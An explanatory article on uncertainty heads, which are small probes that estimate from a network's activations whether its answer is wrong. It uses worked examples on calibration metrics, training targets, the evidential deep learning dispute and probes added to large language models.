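# Internal uncertainty heads in neural networks and their use for self-monitoring

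## What is an internal uncertainty head?

An internal uncertainty head is a small module that reads the activations inside a neural network, called the main network, and estimates how likely that network is to be wrong. The main network does the task, such as labelling a photograph or answering a question. The head only produces a score, one per answer in the simplest designs, and a person or another piece of software decides what to do with it.

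Most recent work of this kind concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which can state falsehoods as fluently as facts. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) fitted a head with 2,305 parameters to an already trained language model with about two billion. They wanted software to act on the answers that the head scored highly and send the rest to a human reviewer.

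### From input to answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer after another. In each layer, components called attention heads (unrelated to uncertainty heads) bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this as a running sum in which each component takes the current vector as input and adds its own contribution. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Alves and Vermeersch used Google's gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers and hidden states with 2,304 entries each.

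Suppose the input is the question "What is the capital of Australia?" After the last layer, the network multiplies the final token's hidden state by a large matrix and gets one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $s_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

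A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. If it had only three, with made-up logits of 4 for "Sydney", 3 for "Canberra" and 1 for "Melbourne", the softmax would give them probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. A model that always picks the most likely token would output "Sydney", which is wrong. It would then add that token to the text and repeat the whole pass for the next one, until the answer was complete.

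The head branches off just before the logits. Once the model had written an answer, Alves and Vermeersch took the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the question and answer together, because that is the only position whose attention covers the whole sequence. They put its 2,304 entries on a common scale, which gives a vector $\mathbf{z}$, and computed

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b)$$

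Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight per entry, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An output of 0.3 means an estimated 30% chance that the answer is right. The head does not change the answer. When researchers fit a head this simple to a frozen network (one whose weights no longer change) to test what its activations contain, they often call it a probe.

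### Output confidence and how it fails

The cheapest estimate of uncertainty needs no head at all. Output confidence uses only the final probabilities. One version is the largest probability, 0.705 in the Sydney example. Another is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when three tokens share it equally. The Sydney distribution has an entropy of 0.71 nats.

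These numbers often help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) analyzed DeepSeek-v3.2's answers to 12,032 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The model's average entropy was 0.844 nats on the questions it got right and 1.567 nats on those it got wrong. Its average top probability was 0.554 for right answers and 0.249 for wrong ones.

Averages hide the bad cases, though. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and as "stone wall" with 88%. Part of the reason is that softmax outputs must add up to one, so the softmax only compares the available options with each other. A token whose logit is one higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability, whether the training data contained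 a million similar inputs or none.

A language model's probabilities can also mislead because they measure how likely the next token is, not whether the finished answer is true. If people often write "Sydney" after questions about Australia's capital, "Sydney" may be a good prediction of the text but is still the wrong answer. A correct answer can also look doubtful when its probability is split between equivalent wordings, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot makes its confidence less trustworthy, even where it improves accuracy. One reason they give is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can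 raise a model's score but never lower it.

A head starts from the same final vector, or an earlier one, but learns from labelled examples which patterns among thousands of numbers go along with errors, instead of applying a fixed formula. Liang and colleagues give an example of why this might help. When a small Qwen model was asked a mathematics question, its sampled answers all gave the same wrong result, but its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A single example is little evidence of how often this happens.

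### Two kinds of uncertainty

A single probability does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who knows no Swahili would put 50% on the coin landing heads and 50% on "kichwa" meaning "head" rather than "tail". The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means that it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the matter itself and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. The uncertainty about "kichwa" is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, which a dictionary would supply. For a language model, the usual aleatoric case is a question with several valid readings, and the usual epistemic case is an obscure fact that it never learned.

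Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss. Given the coin's full physical state, one could predict the landing better than chance, and uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric would become epistemic.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the epistemic part. A standard method averages the predictions of several candidate versions of a model and splits the entropy of that average into two parts. The average entropy of the individual candidates counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which reflects their disagreement, counts as epistemic. Suppose two candidates remain, one certain of heads and the other certain of tails. Their averaged prediction is fifty-fifty, with an entropy of $\ln 2$, but each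 candidate's own entropy is zero, so under this method the uncertainty is entirely epistemic and as large as it can be. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, uses a similar case to show that this result conflicts with definitions based on how many candidates remain, under which the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero because only two are left.

Most heads avoid this dispute because their designers train them on right-or-wrong labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing a score against correctness amounts to testing it for epistemic uncertainty. That claim seems too strong. If a question has two defensible answers and the answer key lists only one, some answers will be marked wrong no matter how much the model knows, and a head will learn to predict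 those errors too.

### How heads differ

The designer of an uncertainty head must decide which activations it takes as input, what it learns to predict, and whether its training can change the main network.

The simplest input is a single hidden state, as in the Gemma example. A head can also use attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), describes heads that take both attention weights and logits as input. Artem Shelmanov, who led that work, says in the article that detectors built on hidden states tend to memorise which topics a model handles well, and so miss a more general notion of confidence. His heads are small transformers, the type of network that language models use, with 10 to 20 million parameters, thousands of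 times as many as the linear head has.

What the head learns to predict depends on what its designers can label. Alves and Vermeersch marked whole answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. Shelmanov's group had a second language model judge individual claims inside longer texts. In this scheme, tokens that belong to no claim do not affect the head's training. *Gaokerena* (2026), a report on small Persian medical models, builds on the same scheme. Other heads learn to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meanings of several sampled answers to one question vary. Computing it requires no answer key.

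Uncertainty heads differ in whether training them also changes the main network. A network learns by computing a loss, a number that measures its error, and passing corrections backward through its layers. In post-hoc training, the main network is already trained and frozen, so the corrections change only the head. In joint training, both learn at once, and the head's loss can change the hidden states that the head reads. A designer can also train both at once but insert a stop-gradient, an operation that lets the head read activations but blocks its corrections from reaching the layers below.

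Whether the network is frozen or trained jointly with the head affects what a good result proves. A head on a frozen network can only pick up information that the network already held. After joint training, the head's own loss may have put the information there. All the heads described above were added to language models that had already been trained. Evidence on joint training from initialisation comes mainly from small or specialised networks, and findings from one setting may well not hold in the other.

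### Scoring a head

Six invented answers are enough to show how researchers grade a head. The score is the head's estimated chance that the answer is right.

| Answer | Head's score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | yes |
| B | 0.55 | yes |
| C | 0.50 | yes |
| D | 0.40 | no |
| E | 0.35 | yes |
| F | 0.10 | no |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The four correct and two wrong answers here make eight pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except E against D, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

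Calibration asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean, so that answers given 80% turn out right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by score, takes the gap between the share of correct answers and the average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

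Suppose we split the answers into two bins, one for scores of 0.5 and above and one for the rest. A, B and C, in the upper bin, have an average score of 0.55, but all three are correct, so the gap between average score and accuracy is 0.45. D, E and F, in the lower bin, have an average score of 0.283, and one of the three is correct, so the gap is 0.05. The bins are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.25, which is poor. The head ranks the answers well but badly understates how likely they are to be correct.

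That fault is easy to fix. Changing the scores for A to F to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 lowers the ECE to 0.01 and leaves the AUROC at 0.875, because the order stays the same. A bad ranking can't be fixed by changing the scores while keeping their order. If all six answers get the score 2/3, the overall share of correct answers, the ECE is zero, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because every pair is tied. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. With each answer in its own bin, the original scores give an ECE of 0.42 instead of 0.25.

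The Gemma head behaved much like the toy one. Alves and Vermeersch measured an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.22, with scores that were too low. They attribute this partly to their training set-up, which gave correct answers less weight. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones without changing their order, cut the ECE to 0.006. They also had the model state its confidence with each answer. Before any rescaling, these stated scores had a much better ECE than the head's, 0.07, but an AUROC of only 0.57, because they clustered around the model's average accuracy. But nearly all the test questions came with a passage containing the answer. On the 164 that did not, the head's AUROC was 0.62, with a wide margin of error.

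*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also reports good ranking with poor calibration, in the output probabilities and self-assessments of several open models. For comparison, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published confidence measures of all kinds mostly have AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Even a high AUROC may simply reflect something like solution length. Long solutions are wrong more often, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out, so a head that had learned only length could still do better than guessing.

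### What "self-monitoring" can mean

MBZUAI describes the signal its heads extract as a model's "self-knowledge", and researchers in this field often describe models as monitoring themselves. Describing a model this way involves three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that an outside observer can estimate uncertainty from the activations. A head supports this claim if it ranks new answers clearly better than chance, as long as length and similar cues don't explain the result.

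A stronger claim is that the network itself uses the signal, meaning that its later computation would change without it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) makes a claim of this kind in its title. No AUROC can establish this, because a hidden state may contain information that does not affect later computation. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out. The signal can also be faint. *U-Space* (2026) recovers uncertainty from the hidden state at the end of a model's reasoning by measuring how far that state points along directions tied to words for uncertainty. When the same study decoded the state into its 15 likeliest tokens, such words appeared in at most 0.1% of cases.

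Finally, the whole system (main network, head and surrounding software) may act on the score. Alves and Vermeersch propose a gate that releases answers scoring above a threshold and passes the others to a reviewer. Liang and colleagues list further options, such as revising the answer or asking the user to clarify the question. A system can do all of this without its main network using the score. In the Gemma example, the score never goes back into the model, so the model would write the same answers without the head.

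## What is the head trained to predict?

The Gemma head learned from answers marked right or wrong. Other heads learn to predict the probability that the main network assigned to the true answer, the main network's loss, the variance of a measurement, or how much the network's output changes across repeated runs. The target determines what the score means, where the labels come from, and whether the score can distinguish a question with several good answers from one the network never learned to answer.

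### Right or wrong

Let $c$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat{p}$ be the head's output. The usual loss for this target is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\bigl[c \ln \hat{p} + (1-c)\ln(1-\hat{p})\bigr]$$

When the head outputs 0.3, its loss is 0.36 if the answer is wrong and 1.20 if it is right. If 30% of the answers with a certain pattern of activations are right, the head's average loss on them is lowest when it outputs 0.3. With enough training data, the output therefore approximates the probability that the answer is right.

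That holds only if every answer counts equally. If correct answers have a weight of $w$ and wrong answers a weight of 1, the best output for a group in which a fraction $q$ of the answers are correct is $wq/(wq+1-q)$ instead of $q$. For example, if two thirds of the answers are correct and $w$ is one half, the head should output 0.5. This helps explain why the Gemma head's scores were too low.

In a labelled image dataset, the existing labels are enough to mark each of the network's answers right or wrong, but marking a language model's free-form answers requires a reference answer or a judge. A good network also makes few mistakes, so the head has few errors to learn from. The right-or-wrong label is coarse, because an answer the network barely got right is labelled 1, just like an answer it got right easily.

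### The probability of the true class

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed a finer target for image classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", and the animal is a dog. Output confidence is 0.6, but the true-class probability is only 0.3:

$$\mathrm{TCP}(x, y^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid x)$$

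Here $x$ is the input and $y^*$ is its true class. If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the classifier must be right, because no other class can have more. If it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the classifier must be wrong, because some other class has at least $1/K$. The dog photograph falls below 1/3, so the classifier must be wrong about it. With ten classes, a classifier that gives the true class a probability of 0.3 could be right or wrong. It would be wrong if another class had 0.6, and right if the other nine shared the remaining 0.7 evenly.

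Nobody knows the true class of a new photograph, so Corbière and colleagues trained a head, ConfidNet, to predict this number from the classifier's activations. ConfidNet reads the penultimate layer, passes it through five further layers and outputs a score $\hat{c}$ between 0 and 1. Its loss is the squared difference from the target, averaged over $N$ training images:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat{c}(x_i) - \mathrm{TCP}(x_i, y_i^*)\bigr)^2$$

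The classifier stayed frozen during this stage. Adjusting a copy of its earlier layers to suit the head then raised the results by one or two points without changing the original predictions.

The researchers measured how well each score picked out errors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a threshold catches most errors with few false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, output confidence scored 45.4% and ConfidNet 49.9%. The gain was much larger for a simple network that read handwritten digits (37.7% to 57.4%) and smaller on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 (72.0% to 73.7%). The same head trained on right-or-wrong labels reached 48.0% on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspect that ConfidNet's finer target helps most when errors are scarce. But the two targets differ by only about two points on CIFAR-10, so the choice between them may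 matter less than having a trained head at all.

ConfidNet learned from the same images as the classifier, which is a little worrying because a network usually does better on images it has already trained on. Training the head on a held-out tenth of the images did not help on most datasets. For the simple digit network, the score fell from 57.3% to 33.4% because the held-out set was so small that it contained very few errors. The exception was CIFAR-100, where the score rose slightly. The classifier there got 96% of its training images right but only 66% of the held-out images.

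### The main network's own loss

A classifier's usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the true-class probability, $\ell = -\ln P(Y = y^* \mid x)$. For the dog photograph it is $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20. A head that predicted $\ell$ perfectly would therefore rank inputs in the reverse order of a perfect ConfidNet.

Real heads don't predict perfectly, and the choice of target affects which errors training reduces most. True-class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by only 0.009, but the corresponding losses are 4.6 and 6.9. A head trained with squared error on the loss has to fit that gap, whereas the small difference in probability barely affects ConfidNet's training. Loss is the better target if confident mistakes are the main worry, although a few extreme examples can then dominate the training.

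Loss labels are also easy to collect, because a language model has a loss on every token of ordinary text and nobody has to judge an answer. A related design predicts the network's own next activations, which also requires no answer key. But a high loss need not mean a mistake. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.95 to one of two answers, and that answer is right only half the time. Its average loss is 1.52 nats, about the same as for a question with four or five equally likely answers where the network predicts the correct probabilities.

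### A predicted variance

When the answer is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the main network can output a best guess $\mu$ and the head a variance $\sigma^2$, which says how far the true value is likely to fall from the guess. The standard loss is the negative log-likelihood of a normal (Gaussian) distribution. For an observed value $y$, leaving out a constant, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

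The head learns to predict the variance without labels for it. If the main network's prediction is off by 2, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19 and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The first term of the loss penalises predicting too much variance, and the second penalises predicting too little. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, here 4, or the average squared error for a group of similar cases. When the main network is frozen, the head learns that average. When the two are trained together, dividing the squared error by $\sigma^2$ also changes how strongly each example corrects the main network.

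Researchers usually describe this variance as aleatoric. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue in general that a model fitted to observed outcomes estimates how random those outcomes are, but cannot express how far its own estimate may be from the truth. However, the variance is purely aleatoric only if $\mu$ is correct, because the head counts any systematic error in the main network's predictions as noise.

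### The spread over repeated runs

Some heads learn to predict how much the main network's output varies, instead of learning from right answers. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, usually only during training. Leaving it on afterwards makes each run give a slightly different output, and many researchers treat the spread of these outputs as a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the answer depends on which units are active, the training data probably did not determine it.

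Suppose four runs each give a probability of 0.5, and on another input four runs give 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Both have a mean of 0.5, so the averaged output is the same. The sample standard deviation over $M$ runs with outputs $p_t$ and mean $\bar{p}$ is

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{t=1}^{M}(p_t - \bar{p})^2}$$

It is 0 for the first input. For the second, each output is 0.4 from the mean, so $u = \sqrt{0.64/3}$, or about 0.46.

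This method needs many runs for every input, so Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *FoMo-X*, trained a head to predict the result in a single run. Their frozen main network reads a table of normal records and gives each new record a probability of being an outlier. For each training record, they ran this network ten times with a tenth of its units switched off and computed $u$. The head then learned to predict $\ln(u + \varepsilon)$ from the record's hidden state, with the absolute difference as its loss. The logarithm keeps large spreads from dominating the loss, and $\varepsilon$, set to one millionth, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. In the toy case, the targets would be about −13.8 and −0.77.

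All the training tables were synthetic. On new synthetic tables, the head ranked records in almost the same order as dropout did, with a rank correlation of about 0.99 (1 means identical order). On most of 47 real datasets, the correlation was at least 0.90. Running this head and a second one added less than 2% to the computing time. However, a head that predicted the detector's accuracy on a whole dataset did not transfer to real data, with a correlation of 0.95 on synthetic tables and −0.01 on real ones.

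The 0.99 measures agreement with dropout and doesn't show that the head finds mistakes. If all ten runs give an outlier a probability of 0.01, the spread is zero and the head learns to report almost no uncertainty about a wrong answer. Heads trained on semantic entropy have the same limitation, because their labels come from the spread of sampled answers.

### Why errors mix ambiguity with ignorance

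Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples of a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa" show why a head trained on observed errors can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If a network answers thousands of two-option questions about coin tosses and thousands about Swahili words it has never seen, and always gives each option a probability of 0.5, it gets half of each group right. A head trained on correctness therefore does best by outputting 0.5 for both groups. The true-class probability is also the same for both groups (0.5), as is the loss (0.69).

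The hidden states for coins and for Swahili words probably differ a lot, and a head could learn to tell them apart. But training on these labels doesn't teach it to score them differently. More data of the same sort wouldn't change this, because the error rates really are equal.

The same thing happens with numbers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning*, use a standard decomposition of expected squared error. If $f(x)$ is the true value, $\hat{f}(x)$ the prediction and $\sigma_1^2$ the variance of the noise in the observation, then

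$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\hat{f})^2\bigr] = \sigma_1^2 + \bigl(\mathbb{E}\hat{f} - f\bigr)^2 + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}\hat{f})^2\bigr]$$

The noise term is aleatoric, and the remaining terms, which measure how far the average prediction is from the truth and how much predictions vary between differently trained models, are epistemic. A variance head doesn't separate the two kinds. If one network predicts the temperature correctly but the thermometer has a noise variance of 4, and another is always 2 degrees off but the thermometer is perfect, the average squared error is 4 in both cases, and so is the output of a variance head. Dropout spread estimates only the last term, so it misses a mistake that every run repeats.

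A designer can partly control what a correctness head predicts by choosing its training questions. If every question has one clear answer, nearly all errors come from ignorance, so the head will mostly learn to predict ignorance. Its score on an ambiguous question is then hard to interpret, because its training data contained no such questions.

### The dispute over evidential deep learning

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) claimed in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* that a network could learn to report its epistemic uncertainty in a single run, from ordinary labelled examples. Their method replaces the softmax. For each of $K$ classes the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is zero or more, and from these amounts one computes

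$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. It is spread out when $S$ is small and narrow when $S$ is large. Its mean is the prediction $p_k$. The quantity $u$, often called vacuity, is 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks as evidence grows.

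*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) distinguishes four cases. With made-up evidence for two classes, they look like this:

| Case | Evidence | Probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class dominant, certain | 98 and 0 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| One class dominant, uncertain | 2 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Balanced, certain | 49 and 49 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.02 |
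| Balanced, uncertain | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 |

A coin that the network knows well belongs in the third row of the table, and "kichwa" belongs in the fourth. A network that learned to fill in the table correctly would have solved the problem. Sensoy and colleagues also reported unprecedented success at detecting inputs unlike the training data.

The dispute is about whether training can give the evidence this meaning. In simplified form, the loss for one example is

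$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\bigl[\lVert \boldsymbol{\pi} - \mathbf{y}\rVert^2\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}) \,\Vert\, \mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is a set of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet, and $\mathbf{y}$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The second term is a regulariser that pulls the distribution toward the no-evidence state. The designer chooses its strength $\lambda$.

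For a fair coin, the first term averages 0.667 with no evidence and 0.505 with evidence of 49 on each side. It approaches 0.5 as the evidence grows without limit. Claiming more evidence always lowers the term, whether the training set contained ten tosses or ten million. Only the regulariser stops the claimed evidence from growing, and it does not depend on the number of tosses either.

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that losses used to train a network to predict a distribution over probabilities give it no incentive to represent its ignorance faithfully. Ordinary losses can reward faithful probabilities, because outcomes reveal over time whether the probabilities were right, but a single observed label gives too little information about a distribution over probabilities. *On Second-Order Scoring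 Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same researchers, finds that no loss seems to reward a faithful distribution of this kind, and concludes that learning one requires a prior assumption.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what the training converges to. For a widely used version with a logarithmic loss, the ideal solution is

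$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{P(Y = k \mid x)}{\lambda}$$

The formula doesn't include the size of the training set. For a fair coin, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives $\alpha$ values of 6 and 6 and a vacuity of 0.17, while $\lambda = 0.01$ gives 51 and 51 and a vacuity of 0.02. The designer therefore sets the vacuity by choosing $\lambda$. The original squared-error version also has a fixed target, though without such a simple formula. When Shen and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of data, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

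The critics disagree about some of the mathematics. Shen and colleagues say the proofs in the 2022 paper take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to be zero, when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, an entropy regulariser rules out a complete collapse to a single point. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) still cites the collapse result and treats evidential learning as a useful heuristic. The practical objection still holds after the correction, because the amount of data does not determine the spread in either account.

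Shen and colleagues argue that the method detected unfamiliar inputs so well because training pushes total evidence up on familiar ones. A low total can therefore flag an unfamiliar input without measuring ignorance in any deeper sense. In their tests on CIFAR-10, detection generally improved as $\lambda$ got smaller, which is odd if the evidence is supposed to be calibrated. Jürgens and colleagues add that detection only requires unfamiliar inputs to get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones, so it can work even if the scores themselves are meaningless.

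Defenders have replied with a firmer derivation of the method. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives a training objective from variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian updating. But Shen and colleagues had already analyzed an objective justified this way and found the same dependence on $\lambda$, so a derivation alone doesn't answer them. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, reinterpret vacuity as "distributional" uncertainty, the spread of the Dirichlet for one fixed network, and accept that it does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They show that vacuity closely follows other measures of distributional uncertainty, as expected, because all of these shrink roughly in proportion to $1/S$. As they corrupted the images, however, vacuity followed a different trend from the disagreement among separately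 trained networks, which is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Their version is a better detector. It scored 92.6% at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, with a standard deviation of 6 points over runs, against 79.1% for the original method. But they concede most of what the critics said on the central question. The older reading is still in use. The software library *probly* (2026) reports vacuity as epistemic uncertainty, and *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the claim that evidential networks supply both kinds of uncertainty in one run.

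### What one run can identify

A single run can still yield an estimate of ignorance, but only if the training includes information about ignorance, which one label per input does not provide.

The training target can come from several trained networks. Shen and colleagues trained networks on different random subsets of the data, then taught one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. This was among the best methods they tested, especially on CIFAR-100, and its epistemic uncertainty shrank as the data grew, as it should. FoMo-X does the same with disagreement among dropout runs. Both methods need only one run in use because the many runs happen during training.

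Uncertainty can also be estimated from how far an input lies from the training data. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) runs the training inputs through a frozen network once and stores a compressed record of the activations. For a new input, the method compares its activations with the 50 nearest stored points and gives higher uncertainty the further away they are. It uses no error labels and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. It correctly gives low epistemic uncertainty to noisy regions that the training data covers well, but it also gives low uncertainty to regions where the network has seen many examples and still learned the wrong rule.

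The most direct label would be the amount of training data behind each prediction. *Decoupling Is Not Identification* (Wang, 2026) tested this on a tiny language model that predicts the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight. The text is small enough to count exactly how often each eight-character context occurs. Wang gave the head separate outputs for the prediction and the total evidence $S$ because the original formulas tie them together. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 requires an $S$ of at least 100, so the network can't give a confident prediction and also indicate that it rests on little data.

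Even with separate outputs, the evidence from standard evidential training had a rank correlation of only 0.001 with the true counts after Wang controlled for the model's confidence. Training the head on the counts raised the correlation to 0.20, even for contexts whose counts Wang had withheld from the head. When a rare and a common withheld context had the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence, the count-trained head gave the common one more evidence 82% of the time. It also distinguished contexts that never occurred in training from those that did, with an AUROC of 0.77, while the entropy of an ordinary model was at chance. But its outputs were poor estimates of the actual counts, and a constant guess had a smaller average error across the withheld contexts.

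The study covers one novel and one very small model, and its single author used AI tools for much of the work, so the numbers may not carry over to large models. The most useful result is probably from the last test, in which Wang used the scores to decide which predictions to trust. When predictions were accepted from most to least certain, the average error rate was 0.28 if ranked by entropy and 0.52 if ranked by vacuity. Adding vacuity to the entropy score did not improve the result. About 56% of the errors came in contexts the model had seen in training, where more than one next letter was often possible.

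## How well do heads added to a finished language model work, and how far do they transfer?

A head added to a finished language model is usually better than output confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones when the questions resemble those the head was trained on. It keeps some of that advantage on new material, but the amount varies a lot between tests. Tests on new material matter because a head can score well on familiar questions just by learning which topics the model handles badly.

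### Two early heads

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. An added head gives this estimate at the last token of the question, before the model writes an answer. The true P(IK) is the share of the model's own answers that are right when it answers the question many times, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. If 30% of its answers to a trivia question are right, the true P(IK) for that question is 0.3.

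The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. A head trained only on trivia questions still helped to pick out the arithmetic problems, programming tasks and sentence completions that a model would get right, but its probabilities were badly calibrated on these new tasks. Although the training questions came with no added context, the head's score rose when the researchers put a relevant source text in front of a trivia question. The score also changed sensibly with both good and bad hints for mathematics problems. This suggests that the head did more than recognise hard topics.

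A head could also learn how hard a question is for any model, rather than what its own model knows. Kadavath and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The difference was small, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the score.

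The paper describes this training as finetuning, which normally changes the main network's weights as well as the head's. The P(IK) results are therefore good evidence that a language model can learn to estimate what it knows, but weaker evidence that a finished model already contains that estimate.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) kept the language model frozen, as *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) confirms. Their classifier, SAPLMA, takes the hidden state for a statement, passes it through three small layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and outputs a probability that the statement is true. They tested it on two models with about seven billion parameters each, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). For each of five layers, from the middle of the language model to the end, they trained the classifier on statements about five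 topics and tested it on a sixth.

Holding out a topic was a sensible precaution, but the set-up differs from error detection because the language model was given these statements and did not generate them. A model may well detect false sentences that it would never have produced, but this doesn't help much with the false sentences it does produce.

The training statements were also all affirmative, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out, so the classifier could not learn how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of classifier on original and altered versions of true and false statements, and concluded that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

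### A head that reads attention

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) uses a head to look for false claims in text that the model itself wrote. The head estimates the chance that a claim is false, so a high score means the opposite of a high score from the Gemma head. In an example sentence about Madonna's awards, this head gives 0.91 to the false claim that she won 20 Grammys and 0.31 to the claim that she won a Golden Globe.

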